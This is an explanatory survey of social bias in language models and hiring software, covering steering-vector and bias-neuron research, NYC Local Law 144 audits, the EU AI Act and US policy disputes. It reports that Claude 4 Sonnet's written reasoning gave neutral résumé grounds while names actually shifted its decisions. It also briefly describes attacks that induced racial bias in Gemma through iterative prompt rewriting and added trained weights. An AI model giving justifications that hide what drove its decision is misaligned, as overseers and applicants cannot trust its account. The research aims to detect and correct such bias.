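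*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) gave models prompts that mentioned a person's group and occupation, and scored the expertise in the models' responses. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but did not much change the groups' ranking. However, one Gemma model's scores fell for prompts about white people.

### Must debiasing happen in pre-training?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pre-training. The best argument for this is that stereotypes that survive post-training can resurface when a prompt prevents the model from declining to answer, as they did in UnQover. Developers cannot anticipate every such prompt, and a model that had never learned a stereotype would not need a rule against expressing it.

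However, the study's post-trained models had received only ordinary post-training, which aims mainly at helpful and acceptable answers. The results show that this training leaves sentence preferences mostly unchanged, but a method designed to remove those preferences might still work. Researchers have also tried intervening on a finished model's activations. The study's experiments with pre-training text did not identify a selection that reliably lowers bias. Removing stereotypes from a model may require earlier intervention, but nobody yet knows which text developers should change.

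Post-training can remove some of the bias in a model's decisions about people, but it can also make that bias worse. It nearly eliminated the racial gaps in Gemma 3 and Granite 4, but doubled OLMo 3's penalty for older applicants. A developer who had removed every stereotype from the pre-training text would therefore still have to check for penalties that arise during post-training.

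## What happens inside a model when group membership affects its answer?

If a model invites Tamika to an interview but rejects Todd, whose résumé is identical, the names must have changed the activations that led to the answer. Researchers can look for the part of those activations that carries information about race or sex, alter it, and check whether the decision changes. One way to do this is activation patching, which earlier helped locate stereotypes in models at different stages of training. Most research on decisions about people uses a simpler method that treats a concept as a direction in the model's activations.

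### Concepts as directions

At each layer, a language model represents every word fragment as a list of numbers, often several thousand, that work like the coordinates of a point in space. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in this space. Moving the point in one direction might make the model process a text as more about a woman, and moving it in the opposite direction as more about a man.

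The usual way to find such a direction is the difference in means. Researchers run many prompts about women and many about men, average the activations h at one layer for each set, and subtract:

v = mean of h over prompts about women − mean of h over prompts about men

Suppose a layer had only two numbers. Two prompts about women produce (6, 1) and (8, 5), and two about men produce (1, 1) and (3, 5). The averages are (7, 3) and (2, 3), so their difference, v, is (5, 0). The second number varies with something else, perhaps the job in the prompt, and cancels out because its average is the same in both sets. If most of the women were nurses and most of the men engineers, it would not cancel out, and v would partly represent occupation.

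Let u be v scaled to length 1, here (1, 0). The projection h·u measures how far an activation lies along the direction. It averages 7 for women and 2 for men, with a midpoint b of 4.5. Researchers then edit activations in one of three ways while the model runs:

| Edit | Formula | Effect on (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of the direction (steering) | h + αv | (1, 1) if α = −1 |
| Remove the direction | h − (h·u)u | (0, 1) |
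| Move to the midpoint | h − (h·u − b)u | (4.5, 1) |

In this example, removing the direction leaves a projection of 0, which is further from the women's average than the men's average is, so the removal isn't neutral. Setting the projection to the midpoint between the two averages avoids this problem.

As with the X-ray models described earlier, a model may carry information about race without using it. Researchers therefore edit the direction and check whether the decision changes, which would show that the direction can influence it. An ordinary name may still not move the activations far enough to matter, and several of the studies below don't test whether it does.

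### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this method to a bias they had first found in models' decisions. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a warning not to favour or discriminate against historically disadvantaged groups. With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models.

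The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and text about company culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. These details produced the gaps of up to 12 points mentioned earlier, even though the prompts still contained the same instructions against bias. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's text, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

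The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted a passage in Meta's text about people from varied backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favour minorities. Under Meta's text, the racial gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason briefly before answering, but it returned when the prompt also required the top 10 percent.

Part of the explanation may be that the realistic prompts made models stricter. With simple prompts, the open models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of candidates, which left little room for a gap. With realistic prompts, Mistral Small accepted 40 percent and Gemma 3 12B accepted 54 percent. More candidates were then close to the line between yes and no, where a slight preference can change the decision. The instructions against bias may therefore have reduced bias less in the simple tests than the small gaps suggested.

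Removing names did not eliminate the bias either. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, the open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

### What the models wrote about their decisions

An employer may not be able to detect such bias by reading a model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of three commercial models in conditions where the models' decisions were measurably biased. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

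They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was specifically trained in reasoning, in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but those details never appeared as a factor in its reasoning. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing her transferable government experience and a long career that outweighed the résumé's poor formatting. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, citing its outdated format and his government and military background.

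Both explanations refer to real features of the résumé, and either would look reasonable on its own. The bias is in how much weight the model gave those features, which shows only when the two explanations are compared. Reasoning that never mentions race is therefore weak evidence that race did not affect the answer.

### Editing race and gender

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender in the four open models, using a separate set of short invented scenarios. They divided each number in the difference by its standard deviation so that a few very large activations would not dominate. They then moved the activations to the midpoint at every layer and for every word fragment. Afterward, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5 points.

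The edit also reduced the preference for graduates of Black colleges. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, so this result is the best evidence that the models were responding to race. The direction came from explicit cues in other texts, so the result also means that it captured something more general than a list of names.

The edit had side effects, which varied by model:

| Model | Score on a general knowledge test, before and after | Candidates accepted with realistic prompts, before and after |
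|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot explain all of the change. If an edit brings two groups of equal size to a shared rate between their original rates, the overall rate changes by at most half the gap, or 6 points for a 12-point gap. Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made the model more lenient. An employer using the edited model would have to recheck its standards as well as its fairness.

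The kind of edit matters too. Removing the directions completely, instead of moving to the midpoint, left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that recommend books and films. Removing the gender direction at five layers made the recommendations for men and women more different, perhaps because the edit destabilised the model. Customers of closed commercial models cannot make such edits.

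### A user's estimated expertise

A direction can also stand for a judgement about a person. Fuentes and Mueller, in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, subtracted a model's average activation for novices' sentences ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from its average for experts' sentences ("I've studied this topic in depth for years"). If e is the resulting vector, the expertise score for a prompt is

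E = h · e/‖e‖

where h is the activation at the prompt's last word fragment and ‖e‖ is the length of e. They tested three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, on 100 work-related questions for each of 20 occupations. After each question, the user added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman".

The score was higher for adults than for children, and usually higher when the user's occupation fitted the question. But it also varied with race and gender, which have no bearing on expertise. In Gemma 2 2B, scores were higher for users who called themselves white or Black than for Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma 2 9B, Black and Hispanic women had the highest scores and white men had considerably lower ones.

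These differences had little measured effect on the answers. The researchers measured each answer's reading level, because a model might write more simply for someone it represents as a novice. Reading level hardly changed with race or sex, although steering the model along e did raise and lower it. Answers were simpler for users who said they had a low income. Measuring only reading level could have missed differences in content.

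Fuentes and Mueller then steered the same models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés. The percentage of candidates the models would hire changed a great deal:

| Model | Away from expertise | No steering | Toward expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

In the paper's detailed results, neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly by race or sex. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the four groups' average expertise scores all lay between 34.9 and 35.1. The paper describes this as a case where hidden signals differ between groups even though hiring rates do not, but these results don't support the claim that hidden signals differ. The hiring experiment shows that the direction can change decisions, but not that a candidate's name moves the model along it.

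The direction may also capture more than the trait it is named after, because it closely resembles the directions for collaboration, adaptability and several other desirable traits. Steering may therefore partly add a general good impression. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. All three models are small, and larger models may organise such information differently.

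### Bias neurons

Other researchers look for individual components that produce bias, such as neurons. A neuron is one of the many small units in a layer, and its activation is a single number. If a few neurons caused a stereotype, a developer could switch them off.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, searched for such neurons in three models of 4 to 8 billion weights, using stereotypes in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. One prompt leaves a blank in "___ are always too sensitive about things", and the method compares the probabilities of "women" and "men". It then raises one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w in m small steps and adds up the effect on the gap between the probabilities:

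score = (w/m) × Σ ∂[P(women) − P(men)]/∂w

The sum runs over the m steps, with the slope measured at each. A high score means that the neuron contributes strongly to the stereotyped answer. The researchers silenced the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ's ambiguous questions:

| Model | BBQ bias score, before and after | Accuracy on knowledge tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
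| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47, 0.07 | 53.5%, 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60, 0.47 | 57.1%, 52.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39, 0.29 | 41.0%, 39.5% |

The best result, an 85 percent reduction in Llama's bias score, came with a 10-point loss in accuracy. This makes the reduction hard to interpret, because a model that picked BBQ answers at random would also have a bias score of about zero. Silencing neurons that another method identified as responding only to one kind of biased text reduced the scores by just 1 to 20 percent.

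The neurons also varied by language. In Llama, 31 percent of the top 500 neurons for English were also in the top 500 for Chinese, but Chinese and Filipino shared only 12 percent. Silencing the English neurons might therefore leave much of the bias in Filipino.

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) used a simpler search on three models with up to 3 billion weights. They gave each model pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and picked the neurons whose average activation changed most. Silencing these neurons sometimes lowered bias scores and sometimes raised them. In the smallest Llama model, silencing five neurons lowered the score on ambiguous religion questions from 5.3 to 3.7 percent, but silencing 40 raised it to 6.7 percent. In a larger Llama model, silencing 20 lowered the score from 6.0 to 1.5 percent and reversed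 the bias on questions whose text contained the answer.

Silencing the same five neurons could improve one text and worsen another. In a story about a police officer approaching a Black man, it changed a threat to shoot him into a demand to search him. In a story about a Latino family moving house, the neighbours began to hate them after the change. The effects probably differ because the search ignores the sign of each neuron's effect, so it selects both neurons that promote a stereotype and neurons that suppress it. Silencing only the most responsive neuron changed almost nothing, which suggests that other neurons can compensate.

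Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits, because the smallest model kept 99.49 percent of its performance on five general tests. But they silenced at most 40 of its 131,072 neurons, and silencing so few would probably do little harm whichever ones they chose. They also did not silence randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so silencing other neurons might have produced some of the smaller changes in bias too.

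### "Us versus them"

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (October 2026), Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues examined the connections between model components instead of single neurons. They used prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so ___" for 165 identities, then changed "we" to "they". The bias is the tendency to continue the "we" version with happier words. They estimated each connection's importance to the bias from how much its activation changed when they altered the prompt and how sensitive the bias was to that change.

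The finding that the bias is localised rests partly on a nearly circular measure. Removing the top 5 percent of connections eliminated most of the total importance score, but those connections were chosen using that same score. A more direct test replaced the activations on the top 1 percent of connections with those from an altered prompt. This reduced the bias by 3 percent in GPT-2 Small, 15 percent in GPT-2 Large, 26 percent in Llama 2 7B and 36 percent in Llama 3 8B, compared with 2 to 10 percent for random connections. The selected connections matter more than others, but most of the bias remained after the replacement.

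There is stronger evidence that these connections are unstable. After further training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test, Llama 2 kept only 2 percent of its 300 most important connections for positive remarks about "us", while GPT-2 Small kept 92 percent. In some models, then, a developer who had located the bias would have to search for it again after each round of training.

Changing the connections selected by Prama and colleagues damaged general language ability about as much as changing random ones. On a test of common-sense sentence completion, Llama 2's performance fell by 64 percent with the selected connections and 66 percent with random ones. Prama and colleagues take the damage as a sign that the bias is "entangled" with general language ability, but it probably comes from altering some 5,400 connections at once. The result does not really contradict the findings of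 Martra and colleagues, because they changed only a few dozen neurons.

### Are hidden associations a bias, a risk or just knowledge?

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) provides the clearest case of a hidden association. The researchers created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, showed no racial gap in approvals, but the difference between the two groups' average activations grew from layer to layer. By adding a multiple of this difference at sensitive middle layers, the researchers could reverse nearly all the decisions. Steering white applicants toward the Black average had a much larger effect than the reverse. In Qwen2.5, steering Black applicants toward the white average had the larger effect.

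Swapping a white name for a Black one shifts the activations by the natural difference, on average, but approvals did not change. The steering used 5 to 40 times that difference, which no real name would produce. A large difference also doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the decision. In Gemma, the difference was largest in late layers where steering had little effect.

Cyberey and colleagues kept their steering within the range that ordinary text produces. They first removed an activation's component along a gender or race direction, then added a chosen amount. In simulated trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis, models depended substantially on these directions, even where changing words in the prompt had shown little bias. The directions came from text that included stereotyped traits and occupations, so steering may change more than sex or race. But a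 different way of rewording the prompts also revealed bias that the standard test had missed, so the steering is less likely to have created the effect.

Fuentes and Mueller would call a hidden difference a bias if an irrelevant attribute affects the model's internal assessment of someone's ability. The best argument for this view is that behavioural tests cover only a few situations. People would call a manager prejudiced for privately rating women as less competent, even if he had not yet had a chance to reject one.

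The best argument against erasing a model's information about groups is that the model needs it for legitimate tasks, such as choosing the right pronouns, explaining what Morehouse College is and recognising discrimination when a user describes it. Karvonen and Marks therefore aimed to stop race and gender from influencing decisions without erasing everything the model represents about them. A model can also hold an association without using it in decisions. Gemini linked some Chilean surnames to prestigious schools, but the surnames didn't affect how it scored applicants.

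Recognising a group is different from judging its members. The difference in activations that Tripathy and Buckmann found reflects names, so on its own it may show only that the model distinguishes those names. A lower expertise score for Hispanic users is closer to a prejudice because it concerns ability, but it leaves users worse off only if it affects an answer.

How much risk an association poses depends on what it takes to activate it. An employer could trigger the bias that Karvonen and Marks found just by pasting in text from a careers page. Tripathy and Buckmann needed either extreme steering or a deliberate attack. In one attack, a second language model kept rewriting the prompt until Gemma became biased against Black applicants, without ever openly asking for that. In another, the researchers added fewer than 6,000 weights to a single layer and trained them to make the bias consistent.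 Such attacks are a concern for a lender if outsiders can alter its prompts or its model. But someone who can retrain a model could probably make it penalise any trait it can recognise, so the second attack is weak evidence about whether the original model was prejudiced.

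## Who runs the research, and what are the programmes for?

The studies described so far came from universities, think tanks, government laboratories and the companies that build the systems. People use measurements of bias for different purposes. A police force buying face recognition wants to compare products, a civil rights lawyer wants evidence about one employer, and a developer wants to know whether a new model is ready for release. Lawmakers in New York and the European Union have begun to require work on bias, and New York's law has created a market for auditors.

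### Universities and advocacy groups

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, runs the field's main academic meeting, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). A typical paper from the 2025 meeting in Athens is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), by a team of six from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities. They spent hundreds of hours collecting the bias audits that a New York City law requires employers to publish, then released their data and code with ten recommendations for future laws. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the same documents the way a job seeker would, and Consumer Reports wrote to employers to find any the students had missed.

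Projects like these study whether people outside a company can find out how its system treats them. Researchers have less contact with the people who bring discrimination cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026) describes a March 2026 conference at Stanford for AI researchers and company representatives and for civil rights lawyers and nonprofit leaders, two groups that the organisers say "rarely engage with each other". This lack of contact may help explain why so few of the papers that mention allocative harm try to measure it.

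### Public money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme with Amazon to fund research on fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). NSF described the programme's purpose as making AI trustworthy enough for broad public acceptance, which requires ways to assess and demonstrate fairness. Amazon Science lists 13 projects from the last round, ranging from the theory of algorithms to speech recognition that works for more people.

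Amazon took no part in choosing the projects. This matters because Amazon sells the kind of system such researchers test, including face analysis software that did badly in the 2019 audit.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition for a narrower purpose, which is to let buyers compare products on the same images. It measures each product's errors by group and publishes the results. In New York, by contrast, each employer that uses hiring software has to obtain its own audit, and employers can use different data.

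### Developers' tests and shared resources

Developers have the model, its training data and the conversations people have with it, which are the evidence outsiders most want. OpenAI used such conversations in its study of users' names, but the results developers publish with a new model usually cover much less, often only an accuracy figure for BBQ. An employer cannot learn from that figure how the model will score job applicants.

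Some developers release enough material for outsiders to do the research, such as the checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia. Researchers also use public collections of real chats. But these resources cover only the models and users whose data someone chose to release. Many of the reversed gaps in hiring tests come from commercial models without public checkpoints, so outsiders cannot trace when those gaps arose during training.

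### What a New York audit calculates

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

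The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each share by that of the most successful group to get the impact ratio. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories from federal employment reports, and every combination of sex and category. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to change a tool with a low one.

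The share of each group scoring above the median is a poor measure of bias if an employer interviews only a few applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The employer interviews the top 20 applicants, who are 16 men and 4 women. The impact ratio in the audit is 1, but women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, conclude that the measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, a London company that later produced a fifth of the audit reports Gerchick and colleagues found.

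Auditors may also pool data from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide bias within individual jobs. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for sales jobs, and does the reverse for clerical jobs. In each job, one group passes at two-thirds of the other's rate, but the pooled impact ratio is 1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study of this general problem, in which tools could pass audits while discriminating by race and role. Readers of New York's audits often cannot check for this problem. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 percent of them.

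Employers without enough real data can use "test data" instead, and 16 percent of the audit reports relied on it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to give every group about the same result however the tool behaves, so such an audit provides no information about the tool's bias.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. This information was missing for at least some applicants in 83 percent of the audits, and for most applicants in several. The law requires auditors to report the number of applicants with missing information but excludes them from the impact ratios.

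Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference those applicants could make. If a group has A known applicants, S of whom the tool selected, and x applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate must satisfy

S/(A + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x)/(A + x)

The lower limit is the value if all the missing applicants belong to this group and the tool rejected every one, and the upper limit is the value if it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 300 applicants did not state their sex. If those 300 were all women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 450/1,300, or 35 percent, and the ratio would be 0.69. If they were all women the tool selected, the ratio would be 1.15.

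With these extreme assumptions, 70 percent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. The real problem may be smaller still, but the published audits are not enough to rule it out.

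Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which often excludes American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Small samples give unreliable ratios, but omitting these groups year after year means that nobody learns how the tools treat them.

### How to read the published results

Two studies of the audits report very different figures, but they used different samples and counted different things. In the reports collected for *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger and later collection, counted audits instead and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. A complete audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If 3 percent of all ratios were below 0.8, distributed at random, about half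 of complete audits would contain at least one.

All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing applicants by race, either alone or in combination with sex. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a success rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants. The rest had no clear pattern, as one would expect if some low ratios came from chance differences in small groups.

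Some companies have drawn much stronger conclusions from these audits than the results justify. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit did not state how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

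### How many employers comply?

For *Null Compliance*, students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

Most of the other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer ignores the law, interprets it narrowly or has no such tool, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had decided not to use its tools for jobs in New York.

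Gerchick and colleagues searched more widely, until November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies, although nearly all of them use software to process applications. Audits are required every year, but of 25 reports from 2023, they found a 2024 successor for only 13.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A low impact ratio could help an applicant who sues, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. The auditors also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. The published audits therefore probably show better results than average, and a low share of bad ratios among them is weak evidence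 about hiring software in general.

The city has done little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same documents. The department relied on complaints, but 75 percent of test calls about such tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

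The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), from another law firm, WilmerHale, expects tougher enforcement generally under a new commissioner with more staff and a new data analysis division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks about them. More inspections would make more audits public but would not change the calculation the audits use, so an employer could comply fully while its tool favoured men among the top-scoring candidates.

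### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires more than New York's law. The provider of a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, must detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. New York's law places its duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers often rent their software and have no access to the model or its training data.

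These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the act lists, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
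| High-risk AI covered by existing EU product laws | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A listed system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A private employer could therefore keep using a 2027 recruitment tool for years without the new duties applying. The number of tools that stay exempt will depend on which updates count as substantial. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

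### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider cannot compare errors by ethnicity without knowing, or guessing, people's ethnicity. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Comparing men with women is therefore legally easier than comparing ethnic groups or people with and without a disability.

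Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data, limit access and reuse, and record why the data was needed. It must also delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

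The 2026 amendments extend this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. The EU reasons that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, or from a system outside the high-risk list. The hiring experiments in which text from an employer's careers page produced a racial gap support the point about deployers, because the provider would not have seen that prompt. The extension does not require anyone to test for bias. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers, who were still debating the change, to define the permission narrowly and keep the requirement of strict necessity.

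Two of the safeguards could make testing harder. Article 4a forbids other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. Read literally, this could stop an outside auditor from seeing the records needed to check a provider's results, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. The deletion rule protects the people in the data but may also require a provider to collect it again to test the next version. The article mostly favours privacy over independent checking.

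### The American dispute over "woke AI"

In April 2024 American federal agencies warned that automated systems could break existing discrimination laws. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) lists causes including unrepresentative data, models that nobody can inspect, and use in settings developers did not anticipate. Since 2025 the Trump administration has pursued a different concern, that developers deliberately train political views into their models.

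In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order blames principles of diversity, equity and inclusion for "the suppression or distortion of factual information", MeriTalk reports. In December, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets out two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which covers accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

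The budget office told agencies to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026 and to add the principles to new contracts and, where practicable, to existing ones. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) included them in guidance for its contracting staff. The office's memo also directs vendors to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

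Supporters of the policy start from a reasonable concern. A civil servant who asks a factual question needs an accurate answer, and a developer that trains a model to give politically preferred answers can mislead every user at once. The rule still lets developers sell whatever they like to private customers. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the memo sounds less political than the order and resembles ordinary rules for high-risk contracts.

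The memo's weak point is checking whether a model complies. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides little scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor that chooses its own test of neutrality can choose one on which its model scores well, because the bias benchmarks discussed earlier rank the same models in very different orders.

The neutrality principle would also miss most of the group bias found in this field's experiments, because it concerns judgments that developers build in intentionally. Many hiring models favour women or Black applicants, and others penalise older or disabled ones, but there is little evidence that anyone intended these gaps. A vendor could satisfy the principle while selling a model that gives identical résumés different scores.

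### Unequal results without intent

Two federal agencies have also moved against the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers neutral rules that have discriminatory effects. The consumer finance regulator did so in credit and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in hiring. Both had joined the 2024 warning. In *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, Mills (2026) also reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

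The administration argues, as in the credit rule, that liability for unequal results pushes companies to take race or sex into account. The attorneys general of 14 states replied in September 2026 with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that disparate-impact law covers hidden and unintentional barriers that a ban on deliberate discrimination would miss. The law applies only where a practice excludes people unnecessarily and a less harmful option exists. They add that neither the president nor an agency can repeal a statute by issuing a memo.

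A law limited to deliberate unequal treatment would probably not cover the health-care software that predicted costs, because the software did not use race and could cause harm without anyone intending it.

Federal policy also affects New York's audits. *Null Compliance* explains that the city relied partly on employers' fear of the EEOC to make them fix tools with low impact ratios. If the commission loses interest in such ratios, employers will have less reason to fix their tools but also less reason to hide the results. They would still face some risk from state laws and private lawsuits. In *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, Brown (2026) reports that civil rights advocates fear the federal government will restrict the states too.

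The dispute has clearly changed official guidance. It is harder to tell from the NSF's programme with Amazon whether the dispute has affected research funding. The NSF now lists the programme as archived, but the partners had planned for it to last only three years.

### What the programmes neglect

Research and regulation both concentrate on a few high-stakes decisions. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that prominent audits examine settings such as hiring and child protection, while less attention goes to finding harms that nobody has yet identified. It samples everyday activities instead and asks members of the public which differences matter to them. Researchers have good reason to start with hiring, where a wrong decision denies someone a job, but they will miss some harms if they look only where they expect them, because people also use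 chatbots to write emails, choose restaurants and settle arguments.

Required audits also cover few attributes. Local Law 144 leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes these omissions partly to industry lobbying. Nearly all the auditors they studied reported only the categories that the law requires. A New York audit limited to those categories would miss the penalties for older and disabled applicants, which post-training increased in the experiments described earlier. It would also miss any effect of caste, on which the few existing studies disagree.

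Much of the testing is in English. OpenAI's study of real chats, for example, cannot show whether names affect answers in Hindi or Arabic. Results in English are a poor guide to other languages, because the stereotypes in models' stories and the neurons that contribute to stereotypes vary by language.

There is even less evidence about systems in use. New York's law covers promotion as well as hiring, but Gerchick and colleagues found no audit that focused on promotion. The hiring audits examine one tool at a time, while applicants may pass through several programs and then meet a recruiter. In 86 percent of the audits, the researchers could not identify when the employer had started using the tool. Without a version number, they also could not tell whether a change in impact ratios from one year to the next came from a new model or from different applicants.

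Some of this would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency in a standard format that includes the tool's version and the dates of the data, and that the agency keep all the audits on a public website. Some employers and auditors post each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erases the earlier results.
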